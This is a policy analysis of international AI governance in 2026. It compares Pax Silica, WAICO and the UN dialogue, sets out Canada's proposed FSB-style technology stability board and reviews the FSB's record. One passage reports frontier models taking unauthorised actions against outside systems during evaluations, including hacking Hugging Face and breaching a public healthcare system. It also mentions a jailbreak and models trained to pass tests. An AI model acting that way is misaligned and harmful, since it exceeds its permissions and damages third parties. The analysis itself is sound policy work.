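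A week later the United States hosted a summit of Pax Silica, its supply-chain initiative. Ten partners joined, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, bringing the total to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement on a pro-growth approach to AI. The State Department then offered grants of $1 million to $50 million for a system that would verify the origin of chips and minerals and speed them through customs, starting in Panama.

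Pax Silica shows that many governments will follow the United States when it offers trade and investment. It addresses only one of the dangers Amodei listed, the risk that rivals acquire sensitive technology. American domestic policy also gave allies no ready-made test to adopt. According to Tanner and colleagues, the executive order of 2 June that set up early government access to frontier models does not directly mention testing. The order gives the leading roles to the Treasury and two security agencies. NIST, whose AI centre has testing agreements with five big developers, has only a consultative role.

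### The routes compared

The table includes Pax Silica because it is the closest thing to a US-led coalition that already has members.

| Route | Membership | Main subject | Force | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and dialogue | All 193 UN members in the dialogue; 40 experts on the panel | Evidence and policy discussion | Not binding | Second session in May 2027 |
| WAICO | 38 founding countries, including China and Russia | Access, training and technical standards | A treaty, for countries that ratify it | China and Russia have completed approval |
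| Coalition proposed at Évian | The United States and its partners, without China | Model access, chips and security risks | None yet | A proposal by two companies |
| Pax Silica | 24 partners in June 2026 | Supply chains and investment | Non-binding declaration | In operation |

WAICO has the strongest legal form, but a treaty binds its members only to the duties it contains. A country could comply fully with an agreement to share training courses and still release an untested model. Countries could discuss stricter rules in the UN dialogue, but it has no means of applying them.

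The best argument for an American-led coalition is that the United States is home to most of the leading developers, has most of the computing power, and can use its own law to make companies cooperate. Neither the UN nor WAICO can compel companies in this way. If the United States required a common pre-release evaluation, in which developers test a model for dangerous abilities before offering it to users, American companies would have to comply wherever their customers were.

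Dependence on Washington is also the proposal's main weakness. Five days before the lunch, the Commerce Department had imposed its export controls on Anthropic's models because of a reported jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). Anthropic had to switch the models off worldwide, including for customers in allied countries. Cameron Kerry, who co-wrote the Brookings briefing on the summer's summits, argued in a separate article that the embargo had badly damaged the administration's hopes of exporting American AI. A government that joined a US-led coalition for access to models would want some assurance that it would not suddenly lose that access.

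The companies behind the proposal also stood to gain much from it. Restrictions on China would weaken some of Anthropic's and Google's strongest competitors, and the companies could try to shape the standards they would later have to meet. The security concerns may still be valid, but governments would need their own experts to judge which parts of the plan served the public. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, took a middle position in July, arguing that the G7 should accept the offer of AI standards but make them enforceable.

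Excluding China would also leave a safety gap, because people in coalition countries could still download Chinese open models that the coalition had not tested.

### Whether WAICO splits global governance

Tanner and colleagues describe China's plan as an "alternative institutional structure" for AI governance. The worry is that countries will split between rival organisations with different standards, and that governments will choose whichever requires the least of them. Roberts and colleagues warned in 2024 that every new body could weaken the authority of the others.

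Chinese commentators reply that WAICO did not cause the division. Economic Daily, a state newspaper, argued on 15 November that AI governance was already badly fragmented and that developing countries were seriously under-represented in it. Their under-representation is hard to dispute in the case of the G7. France could invite Kenya and Brazil to Évian, but as guests they had no vote on who would be invited next time, whereas Brazil is a founder of WAICO.

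The reply is weaker against the UN, because every WAICO member already has a place in the Global Dialogue, where developing countries are in the majority. China could have avoided the overlap by putting its money and training programmes behind the UN's work. But the UN dialogue has only one more session guaranteed and no programme for delivering technology, so governments that wanted practical help had a reason to look elsewhere.

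The groups' memberships still overlap. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO three weeks later. Togo signed the WAICO agreement and, in the same month, took a seat on the AI for Good Global Commission, a UN-backed group that includes national leaders and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. These countries seem to want whatever each group can offer.

Countries will find it easy to belong to several groups as long as those groups mainly provide training and investment and issue declarations. It would become much harder if WAICO adopted technical standards that conflicted with European or American ones. Kazakhstan would then have to choose one set of standards or make its companies meet both.

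## September 2026: Canada proposes a technology stability board

In mid-September 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed an international AI body similar to the Financial Stability Board (FSB). Three months earlier, at Évian, he had reportedly agreed that the United States could lead a coalition on AI. In their September statements, Carney and his AI minister, Evan Solomon, described the body in only a few sentences. Solomon wants it to evaluate AI models, but the FSB does not test products.

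### What Carney and Solomon said

Carney raised the idea in a Bloomberg interview in the week of 14 September. He said countries needed to coordinate and that "ultimately" a technology stability board "along the lines of the Financial Stability Board would make sense", according to paNOW's *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). The word "ultimately" suggests he expected looser cooperation to come first.

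The interview came during a public argument about the pace of AI development. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him.

According to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026), Solomon added that the board "would evaluate AI models for testing before they are released". The journalist's paraphrase is ambiguous. It could mean that the board would test models itself, judge the results of national institutes or decide which models need a test. On 22 September Solomon said he had discussed the board with his G7 counterparts that day and had raised AI safety with other G20 countries the previous Friday.

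Solomon was reluctant to present Canada as the leader. Asked on 16 September whether it would lead the effort, he said that no one country was trying to take credit. A week later he told reporters that Canada was "absolutely advocating alongside our partners" for regulation on AI safety. BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) presented his answers as a sign that Canada was not taking a leading role. That could slow the proposal, because some government has to draft the terms, host the first meetings and persuade the others.

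### Where the idea came from

Carney chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018, when governments were rewriting banking rules after the financial crisis. Other central bankers had already compared AI with finance. Fortune (2024) reported that Pablo Hernández de Cos, then chair of the Basel Committee, suggested in January 2024 that governments apply a similar approach to AI.

The Geotechnology Stability Board that Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman proposed in 2023 was also based on the FSB. Eurasia Group, Bremmer's consultancy, describes it as a technocratic body that would work with national regulators to protect geopolitical stability from rapid AI-driven change and respond to disruptions. Solomon's board would instead try to find dangerous models before the public could use them.

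Canadian politicians have helped to start international bodies before. At a G20 summit, Carney recalled that Paul Martin, a former Canadian finance minister, had helped to design the G20 after the Asian financial crisis (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney strengthens trade and investment partnerships*). Canada and France used their G7 presidencies of 2018 and 2019 to prepare the Global Partnership on AI, which had 29 members by 2024 (Government of Canada, 2024). The first Trump administration initially stayed out, then joined in 2020. American opposition to a new body can therefore soften, though the partnership was easy to join because it required very little of its members.

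Canada's domestic policy also points towards joint action. In June 2025, a few months after the government's AI bill lapsed, Solomon said that Canada would not pursue comprehensive AI regulation alone (da Mota, Hall and Osborne, 2025, *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7*). Canada is a middle power, meaning it has diplomatic and economic weight but is not a superpower. Developers could leave its market far more easily than they could leave the markets of a group of large economies.

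Canada held the G7 presidency that year, and da Mota and colleagues urged it to strengthen the group's Hiroshima AI Process. Participating companies fill in a questionnaire about how they manage risk, but nobody evaluates the answers, so a company could submit false information and still receive recognition. The three researchers suggested that governments make reporting compulsory and that a council review the reports and publish recommendations. Such a council would have resembled the FSB more than a testing body does. However, the leaders' AI statement at the Kananaskis summit that June was mainly about helping businesses and governments adopt the technology.

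Canada also made agreements with individual countries. In 2024 Canada and France said they expected Canada's planned AI safety institute and France's evaluation centre to improve knowledge of how to test advanced systems. The Canadian institute opened that November, and the 2026 national AI strategy gave it C$50 million. In October 2025 Carney mentioned a new AI agreement with the UAE, according to Bernama's *Prime Minister’s Remarks for the Media Availability at EQ Hotel*.

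### What the government has not settled

The September statements leave almost every practical question open.

| Question | What Carney or Solomon said | Not settled |
|---|---|---|
| Who would belong? | Solomon spoke with G7 and other G20 countries | The members, and whether China would have a seat |
| Who would test? | The board would evaluate models | Whether its own staff or national institutes would do the work |
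| Which models? | AI models before release | Any threshold of capability or computing power |
| Could a failed test stop a release? | No stated position | Who could stop it, and under which law |
| Who would pay? | No stated position | Whether governments, developers or both would pay |
| What legal form would it take? | Something like the FSB | Whether members would need a treaty |
| Who supports it? | Canada is working with partners | Which governments would join |

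Membership is probably the hardest of these questions. According to the Financial Stability Board's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026), the FSB brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. Both the United States and China belong. A board with similar members could agree on common standards for the countries that build most frontier models. But a detailed test report might explain how to make a model help with a cyberattack, and the United States would be unlikely to share such a report with China. The G7 countries could exchange secrets more easily, but their rules would not cover Chinese developers. Canada could try to solve this by letting many countries discuss standards and giving fewer of them access to test results.

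The effect of a failed test would depend on national law. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and the US government can use export controls, as it did against Anthropic in June. Canada has no AI statute that lets a regulator do the same, so Parliament would have to pass one before a failed test could stop a release there. Other governments might reasonably ask Canada to pass such a law first.

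Members could split the board's costs by a formula, as members of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) do, or the board could charge developers. Fees would spare taxpayers, but a board that relied on them might hesitate to displease the largest companies. A levy that developers had to pay whatever the board found would reduce that risk.

### Why testing does not fit the FSB model

The FSB helps national authorities agree on financial rules and reviews how countries carry them out. It does not approve new kinds of loans or investments before banks can sell them. A body that evaluated AI models would need technical specialists, secure computers and access to unreleased products.

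In April 2026, the FSB was gathering information from its members about the cyber risks of Anthropic's Mythos model so that regulators and central bankers could share it, Claims Journal (2026) reported. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, heads the FSB committee that monitors such risks. Sharing this information helps banks prepare for a dangerous model, but the FSB relies on others to find out what the model can do.

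Canada could resolve the tension by leaving the tests to national institutes or by giving the board its own laboratory. Neither Carney nor Solomon chose between these designs in September.

### A board that coordinates national testers

If national institutes did the testing, the board's job would be to make their results comparable. A release could then go through five steps:

1. The developer tells the board that it plans to release a model above an agreed threshold.
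2. The members choose a lead institute with the right expertise.
3. The lead institute runs the agreed tests, and a second institute repeats some of them.
4. The board's staff compare the findings and send them to the members.
5. Each government decides under its own law whether to allow, restrict or block the model.

This would save developers a lot of time. If ten institutes each needed three weeks with a model, they would take thirty weeks working in turn, or the developer would have to support ten teams at once. With a lead institute and one other to check its work, the developer would deal with only two teams.

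Governments would have to fund institutes that other governments trusted, let outsiders review those institutes, and agree on how to protect dangerous findings. A country without an institute would have to accept results from foreign institutes. Developers would have to provide a nearly finished model several weeks before release, along with a version with the safety filters off, and report later changes.

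Under this design, the board would coordinate and review national authorities, so most of Carney's comparison with the FSB still holds. The board could also start without a treaty. Canada already belongs to the international network of AI institutes and could ask it to do the technical work.

But the existing network works slowly and only gives advice, so there is reason to doubt how much a new board would add. Ministers on the board could improve on this by promising to write the common tests into national law by a fixed date. Without such a promise, the board might do little more than supervise the existing network.

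American participation would matter greatly because NIST's AI centre already has testing agreements with big developers. If the United States stayed out, the other institutes would have to rely on the companies' consent or on European law to obtain American models.

### A board with its own laboratory

An international laboratory would test every model with the same staff, tools and methods. A country that could not afford its own institute would receive the same findings as Britain or Canada. Governments might also trust the results more, because a national institute could face pressure to approve a model from an important domestic company.

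The laboratory would need much more from governments. They would have to agree on a host country, pay for specialists and computing power every year, and decide who could see the results. The host would have to protect confidential files from its own police and intelligence services. It could promise this in national law, but a treaty would give the other members a firmer guarantee. Canada's C$50 million for one national institute is a rough guide to the expense, though a laboratory that tested every frontier model would probably cost more.

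Developers could send the laboratory a copy of the model's weights, but that would make the laboratory a target for thieves and spies. They could instead keep the model on their own computers and let the testers use it through a secure connection. The weights would be safer, but the testers would need proof that they were using the version the developer planned to release. The developer might also record the test questions and use them to train its next model to pass.

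A laboratory could not stop a release unless governments gave it the power to do so or agreed to act on its findings. Under either design, the board would also have trouble testing Chinese models before release. It would need Chinese companies' cooperation, and they would have little reason to help a board that China had not joined.

Coordinating national testers is the more realistic first step, because several institutes already exist and governments could expand their work gradually. An international laboratory would make more sense later, for tests that few countries can afford or cases where two institutes disagree.

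### Reactions in Canada and abroad

Other governments have mostly supported the aims of Carney's proposal without committing to a board. On 16 September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, gave a speech in France that Carney attended. She said Europe wanted to "team up on model evaluation, verification, early warning, AI security" with partners such as Canada and Britain. These tasks would suit a board that coordinated national testers, but her reported remarks do not endorse a new organisation.

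On 22 September Carney also signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Its signatories agreed that UN members should explore an institution that could set standards and make verification possible. Canada's board could become that institution, but the signatories did not choose it.

President Trump told the UN General Assembly the same day that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He had recently dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a hoax. Michael Kratsios, a White House science and technology adviser, had said in February that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Neither man was responding to Carney's proposal, but an international board that examined American models before release would probably meet the same objection. The administration might more readily accept a coordinating board if the US government kept control of the tests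 and of any decision to stop a release.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, criticised Amodei's plan for companies to cooperate on safety under looser antitrust rules. Gomez said a few Silicon Valley companies should not set the standards and then keep others out. He wanted more groups to take part and rules to reflect what the technology can do now and in the near future. France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, likewise said calls to slow down AI served American companies.

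Gomez and Lescure were criticising the companies' calls for a slowdown, not Canada's board, but their concern also applies to pre-release tests. Several weeks of testing would burden Cohere more than OpenAI. A board could reduce this problem by testing only the most capable models and paying for the tests.

### From the September proposal to Shenzhen

On 2 October Carney launched a National Council on AI, whose members include Yoshua Bengio and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives it the mostly domestic task of advising on the national AI strategy, including safety, faster adoption, and Canadian companies and infrastructure. The council could help design the technology stability board, but ministers remain responsible for policy.

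In September Solomon announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to C$300 million in LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, which is trying to build AI that is trustworthy from the start. That is up to six times the AI Safety Institute's funding under the Canadian strategy. LawZero's research might eventually make models easier to trust, but governments would still need a way to test the models that companies release.

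Carney raised international AI governance again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 November. Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026) reported that he called the lack of global rules "an enormous risk" and mentioned dangers to the economy, biosecurity, democracy and human dignity. According to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026), he suggested that countries start by developing ways to monitor AI and sharing lessons from incidents.

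These first steps are more modest than pre-release evaluation and closer to the FSB's work of monitoring risks. China might accept them more readily because its companies would not have to give foreigners an unreleased model. Carney had met President Xi Jinping the day before and, according to the Canadian account, they agreed to strengthen cooperation on global AI governance. The account mentions no coordinating body or timetable.

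The next good opportunity to create the board may come in 2027, when Britain holds the G20 presidency. Britain plans to make AI central to its presidency and to seek shared principles and standards. G20 leaders created the FSB at their London summit in 2009. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block a similar board for AI. Canada would then have to start with a smaller group of countries.

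## How the Financial Stability Board works and whether its method suits AI

Mark Carney's proposed technology stability board would follow the example of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which has coordinated financial regulation since 2009 without power to compel its members. The FSB made the world's largest banks safer, but it has done less well with newer subjects such as crypto-assets, which have more in common with AI than banks do.

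### Members, staff and legal force

The G20 founded the FSB in April 2009, after the collapse of a few large financial institutions led to unemployment and business failures around the world. The FSB took over from the Financial Stability Forum, which had represented mainly rich economies, and added China, India, Brazil and other emerging economies.

The members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions, together with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the committees that write rules for banks, insurers and securities markets. The FSB also consults about 70 other jurisdictions through six regional groups (FSB, 2026).

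The Bank for International Settlements hosts the FSB's secretariat of a few dozen people in Basel. Officials from the member countries do much of the work in committees. The plenary, in which all members sit, decides by consensus and approves a work programme each year. It approved the 2026 programme in November 2025 (FSB, 2025). Each G20 presidency can also ask for particular reports.

The FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) notes that, under the FSB's charter, its decisions "shall not be binding or give rise to any legal rights or obligations". Members have committed to undergo peer review, which the FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms* describes as an obligation of membership, but a government that refused would not be breaking the law. Some reviews examine one country, and others compare how all members have carried out the same reform.

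The FSB looks for dangers that cross several parts of the financial system, gets its members to agree on a response, divides up the work and reports to the G20 on which countries have done what they agreed. It writes few detailed rules itself. The Basel Committee, for example, sets standards for bank capital, and national regulators apply them.

### One rule from start to finish

In the crisis of 2007 and 2008, governments could let a very large failing bank collapse and risk other banks following, or rescue it and leave taxpayers with the losses. Rescues also showed other banks that they could take risks at public expense. In September 2009 the G20 asked the FSB for ways to let large financial groups fail with less disruption.

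Part of the answer was a standard called total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC), which requires the largest banks to raise some of their money from investors who know they may lose it. This money consists of shareholders' capital and long-term debt that the authorities can cancel or turn into shares (a "bail-in").

Since 2022 the standard has required TLAC of at least 18% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and investments with the riskier ones counted more heavily. A bank with $1 trillion of these assets needs $180 billion. If it has $80 billion of capital and $100 billion of suitable debt, and then loses $120 billion, the shareholders lose everything and the bondholders lose $40 billion. The authorities can turn the other $60 billion of debt into shares, so the bank has new capital and can keep serving its depositors.

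The rule took more than twelve years to go from the G20's request to the full requirement.

| Stage | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | September 2009 | The G20 asks the FSB for tools to deal with failing financial groups |
| Choice of banks | November 2011 | The FSB publishes its first list of global systemically important banks, and the G20 endorses a wider plan at Cannes |
| Draft standard | November 2014 | The FSB proposes a minimum of 16% to 20% of risk-weighted assets and asks for comments |
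| Final standard | November 2015 | The FSB sets minimums of 16% from 2019 and 18% from 2022, and G20 leaders endorse them at Antalya |
| National law | 2016 to 2021 | The United States adopts its rule in 2016, the European Union in 2019 and China in 2021 |
| Peer review | 2019 | FSB members review one another's planning for bank failures and find weak progress on funding and cross-border cooperation |
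| Evaluation | 2021 | The FSB concludes that its reforms for the largest banks have brought net benefits to society |
| Published result | December 2023 | The FSB estimates that every bank subject to the final minimum in 2022 meets it |

Except for Brazil, every FSB jurisdiction that is home to one of these banks, or an important host to their foreign business, has issued the requirement. China's banks received more time, with a minimum of 16% from 2025 and 18% from 2028. This is an impressive example of voluntary cooperation, because governments wrote the rule into law even though it was expensive for some of the world's most powerful companies.

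Full compliance did not mean that governments would use the new tools in an emergency. When Credit Suisse failed in March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged a takeover by its rival UBS, with state guarantees, instead of using the planned process. The FSB later found that the bank's loss-absorbing capacity had helped to limit the damage, but recommended that countries prepare better for a bail-in and improve their arrangements for temporary public funding. Three years later, an FSB peer review found that few jurisdictions had public funding arrangements in place that could credibly meet a large failing bank's needs.

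An AI board could have a similar problem. It might report that every developer had completed the agreed tests, while nobody knew whether a government would block the release of a profitable model that failed them.

### How well countries keep their promises

In 2025, at the request of South Africa's G20 presidency, the FSB began to review how well its members had carried out 15 years of reforms. Randal Quarles, a former FSB chair, led the review. His interim report of October 2025 found much progress but also "a concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation in recent years".

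Countries have generally made the most progress on reforms they agreed soon after the financial crisis. Jurisdictions with the vast majority of trading in derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset) now have comprehensive rules on reporting the trades and settling them through central clearing houses. Progress on later reforms has been much more uneven. Under one of these, countries were to collect detailed data on short-term lending backed by securities. One jurisdiction complies fully, 14 comply partly and nine do not comply. Members gave technical and legal reasons for the delay, including confidentiality rules.

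#### The last part of Basel III

The Basel Committee finished the main post-crisis bank rules, known as Basel III, in 2017, and countries were supposed to apply the final part from January 2023. By the end of September 2025, neither the United States nor Britain had done so. American regulators had proposed rules in 2023 that failed to win enough support, and they had not announced a new timetable. Britain planned to start in 2027. The European Union had finished its rules on trading risks but delayed their start.

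The missing jurisdictions include some of the largest financial centres, so a count of countries overstates progress. Delay in one place also gives others a reason to wait, since no government wants its banks to face stricter rules than their foreign competitors. In May 2025, the central bank governors and heads of supervision who oversee the Basel Committee unanimously repeated that they expected to implement Basel III in full, but four months later the United States still had no date for doing so.

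The FSB estimates that Basel III will have taken nearly 20 years from its start to full adoption. Quarles's report argues that calling this merely a matter of timing understates the problem, because the financial system keeps changing while the rules are still being adopted.

#### Crypto-assets

The FSB's work on crypto-assets is a closer comparison with AI. Companies offer crypto services across borders, the technology changes quickly, and many countries had no regulator clearly responsible for crypto when the FSB began this work. The FSB published its recommendations in July 2023, and the G20 leaders endorsed them that year.

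In a January 2024 survey, 93% of members reported that they had rules for crypto-assets or planned to make them, and 62% expected to match the FSB's recommendations by 2025. But in October 2025, a peer review found that few jurisdictions had finished their rules for global stablecoins, which are crypto-assets designed to hold a steady value, and that few of the finished rules fully matched the recommendations. The review also found cooperation across borders to be "fragmented, inconsistent, and insufficient". The FSB's *Implementation Monitoring* warns that such differences let companies choose the most lenient country.

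Two years is a short time to judge a reform, since the rule for large banks took twelve. But an AI board would also have to work with new regulators and a new technology, and AI governance might be needed in less than twelve years.

#### How reliable the figures are

Much of the FSB's evidence on compliance comes from the members themselves. In 2016 the FSB and its partners completed a method for assessing whether countries follow its standard on failing banks, and in 2020 they completed one for insurers. By October 2025, nobody had used either method for a full compliance assessment. The FSB instead publishes members' own reports on selected parts of the standard.

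The IMF and the World Bank, which examine countries' financial systems in a separate programme, have found important gaps and recommended that countries do more to make bail-ins work across borders and to provide failing banks with cash. The FSB itself called progress "evident but uneven" in its 2025 report on failing institutions, according to PostTrade 360's *FSB rounds up 2025 with latest resolution report*. An AI board that relied on governments to report on themselves would probably get an overly favourable picture too.

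### What Andrew Bailey told the G20 about frontier AI

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, became chair of the FSB in 2025. On 31 August 2026 the FSB published his letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, who were meeting in Asheville, North Carolina. Most of the FSB's work on AI concerns how banks use it, but Bailey also wrote about how developers release their models.

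The letter identifies cyberattacks as the most immediate concern. Bailey warned that frontier AI could change "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and damage confidence across the financial system (Vasques, 2026, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*). Many banks depend on the same few technology suppliers, so one successful attack could disrupt many of them at once. Bailey asked firms to prepare for more software flaws and faster repairs. FSB members had already noted in June that rushed repairs could cause problems of their own (FSB, 2026).

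Bailey also told the ministers that many countries lack procedures for overseeing how companies build and release frontier models, according to Fitzgerald's *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*. He argued that differences between countries' laws and cyber defences could create weaknesses, because an incident in one country can affect others. He wanted governments to prioritise "safe and responsible model release and deployment on a global basis".

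In another letter on 30 September, Bailey called more specifically for an agreed way for regulators to test and intervene in models that improve themselves. Lyon (2026), in *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise*, reports that Bailey wanted more testing of frontier models before launch. Popowicz (2026), in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, describes the letter as a call for an AI kill switch.

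Bailey supports pre-release evaluation in his letters, but he did not ask G20 ministers in August to give that job to the FSB or to a new board. The FSB announced only that it was looking at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise", and its mandate is financial stability. The FSB can agree on how a bank should use an AI model, but neither the FSB nor a bank supervisor ordinarily decides whether the developer may release the model.

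The FSB has since worked on AI within its mandate. In October, at the request of the American G20 presidency, it finished a set of sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI. Basar (2026) reports in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* that the safe adoption of AI will remain on the FSB's agenda in 2027. At a plenary in Basel on 16 and 17 November, the FSB expressed concern about the rapid growth of debt that funds AI investment, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026). Borrowers could struggle to repay if AI companies' revenues or valuations fell short of expectations.

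### Whether AI meets the conditions that helped the FSB

Four conditions help to explain why the FSB's rule for the largest banks worked:

- a crisis that hurt many countries at once;
- national regulators with strong legal powers;
- quantities that regulators could measure;
- banks that needed access to every major financial market.

AI meets each of these conditions only in part.

#### A shared crisis

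The financial crisis gave governments a shared experience of failure. By late 2026 AI had caused serious incidents but no comparable disaster. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that models had taken unauthorised action against outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI called one of these cases, in which its model hacked the AI company Hugging Face, a "warning shot". In September it paused testing of a frontier model that had breached Australia's public healthcare system and tried to break into several US federal departments.

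These incidents have worried many officials, including Bailey, but governments have drawn different conclusions from them. Finland and Norway asked for mandatory testing, while President Trump rejected international control. A much worse incident might bring governments together, as the bank failures did. Quarles's report says it is regrettable that countries often need a major crisis before they reform. Waiting for one would be a poor plan, because some of the harm from a dangerous model, such as a biological attack, could be irreversible.

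#### Regulators with legal powers

A bank cannot operate without a licence. Its supervisor can inspect its records, demand more capital and, in many countries, stop it from paying dividends. When FSB members agreed on the rule for large banks, they already had authorities at home that could enforce most of it.

Few countries have anything similar for frontier models. The European Commission and the US government have ways to restrict a model, but Canada has no dedicated AI regulator and Britain's AI Security Institute does not license the models it tests. If these governments agreed on a common standard, several would have to pass a law before they could enforce it. The crypto recommendations faced the same difficulty because some countries' regulators had no clear responsibilities.

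#### Things that regulators can measure

Regulators in New York and Shanghai can both divide a bank's loss-absorbing capacity by its risk-weighted assets and compare the result with the 18% minimum. The calculation is not perfectly objective, because large banks often use their own models to estimate risk. The final Basel III rules therefore limit how far a bank's model can reduce its capital requirement. The standard for large banks also has a second minimum, 6.75% of total exposures, that does not depend on risk weights. Regulators needed many years and a great deal of data to develop these protections.

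No AI test yet produces a number that regulators trust as much, because the result depends heavily on how evaluators set up the test. Governments could agree on a pass mark for a test of biological knowledge, but they don't know what score would show that a model is safe enough to release.

A board could start with things that are easier to count, such as whether outside evaluators had access before release, how many days they had, and how long the developer took to report an incident. These would show whether a company had followed the procedure, although a dangerous model could still pass. Compliance with broadly worded standards is harder to check. For example, the FSB's standard on failing institutions leaves countries a lot of discretion, and the FSB has struggled to establish who complies with it.

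#### Access to major markets

A global bank needs to make payments in dollars and euros and do business in the main financial centres. The countries that host it can set conditions for its local business, so it can't escape the rules by moving its head office.

The threat of losing a market is much weaker in AI than in banking, especially between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. American companies earn money in Europe, which gives European regulators some influence over them. But OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so Chinese regulators have little influence over either company. A Chinese developer can also publish its model's weights without needing a licence or an office abroad.

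The FSB and the Basel Committee list 29 or 30 global systemically important banks each year. Fewer companies than that build frontier AI models, so a new board could more easily publish a similar list of developers and concentrate on them. But the FSB found such lists harder to maintain outside banking. It first listed important insurers in 2013, suspended the list in 2020 and ended it in 2022. It consulted on a method for other financial companies, such as investment funds, in 2014 and 2015 but did not pursue it.

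### The case for copying the FSB

An FSB-style board could start work quickly. The G20 founded the FSB in April 2009, and by September it had produced standards on bankers' pay, a politically sensitive subject. It can still move fairly fast. Its members approved the 2026 work programme in November 2025, circulated the draft practices on AI for comment the following summer and finished them in October, eleven months after approving the programme. A new treaty organisation would probably need longer than that just to negotiate its founding text.

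Joining the FSB is also less risky for governments because it has no treaty. They keep control of their own laws, and they can revise a standard without national parliaments having to ratify the change. This would be useful for AI tests, which will need frequent updates. The American administration has rejected global governance of AI, but it asked the FSB for advice on AI in finance during its G20 presidency. It seems more willing to accept international guidance when American regulators decide how to use it.

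The best argument for the FSB model is that rivals take part in it. The United States and China are both members, and both adopted the rule on loss-absorbing capacity while competing over trade and technology. None of the bodies that governments have started for AI has both countries as members and also uses peer review, as the FSB does. WAICO does not include the United States, Pax Silica does not include China, and the UN dialogue includes both but has no peer review.

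The FSB has limits as a precedent for AI. American and Chinese officials both wanted investors to trust their banks, and the failure of a large bank in either country would have hurt the other. The two governments have a similar common interest in preventing an AI disaster, but each also sees a lead in AI as a source of military power. Cooperation can break down even in finance. Russia remains a member of the FSB, but its authorities have agreed not to take part until further notice. The FSB has continued without them, which suggests that a board could survive the absence of one large member, but an AI board would find it much harder to do without the United States or China, which build most frontier models.

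### Why consensus may not be enough

The FSB can only recommend what its members already agree on. In 2009 the G20 leaders wanted stricter bank rules and asked the FSB to work out the details. They have not given it a similar instruction on AI. In September 2026 the G20 supported an American effort to rely on existing rules for each industry instead of creating new AI regulators, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*. Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission pointed to the dangers that rogue models had exposed, but accepted that it was "not easy to agree among so many different countries". In its statement of AI objectives, published by the G20 Research Group, the G20 supports training, digital infrastructure and "human-centric and reliable approaches", but this is too general for a regulator to work out which models to test.

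A new board would therefore face the same disagreement that has held back other AI talks. If it required consensus, the United States could block a recommendation for mandatory tests, and China could block any test that might expose its companies' secrets. The board could avoid a deadlock by making vague recommendations, but compliance with them would be hard to monitor. It could also decide by majority vote, but the countries that lost might ignore the result.

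Delay is an equally serious problem. The FSB proposed the rule for large banks in November 2014, and the first minimum took effect in January 2019, about 50 months later. In 50 months, the length of software tasks that agents can complete would grow more than a hundredfold, even at the slower of the two rates that the UN's scientific panel gave. A standard for today's agents that took as long would be badly out of date before companies had to follow it.

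An AI board could shorten this delay if its members promised in advance to apply each new version of a test by a fixed date. National laws would then have to refer to the latest version instead of setting out the test itself. Some legislatures would object to giving an international committee so much influence and could reasonably ask to keep the right to reject changes.

Financial regulators may be able to help sooner. The FSB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) covers its recommendations on how financial institutions manage the risks of relying on outside suppliers. National supervisors could build on these and tell banks to buy AI services only from developers whose models had passed agreed tests. Developers would have a commercial reason to cooperate, and countries without an AI law could use their existing powers over banks. The rule would cover only models that banks buy, so it would not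 affect a criminal who downloads an open model. However, it could give evaluators several years of experience with common tests before governments applied them to everyone else.

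## The case for starting with willing countries

A body that decides by consensus can act only once its most reluctant member agrees. Some researchers and politicians therefore want the countries that already agree on AI rules to adopt them first and let others join later. In January 2026 Mark Carney told the World Economic Forum in Davos that countries should build "coalitions that work", one issue at a time. The former British foreign secretary William Hague (2026) quotes the speech in arguing for "plurilateral" networks, meaning agreements among some countries but not all.

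### The argument in four steps

The case for a coalition of the willing has four premises:

1. Agreement among all countries would take too long or produce weak rules.
2. A smaller group can agree on stricter rules sooner.
3. The group's combined market gives developers a reason to follow those rules.
4. Other countries join later, because the rules work or because staying out becomes costly.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) supports the first premise. It finds global coordination on AI close to impossible for now, because the United States and China put national advantage first. But it concludes instead that governments should prepare for an AI-driven crisis and push for joint rules afterwards.

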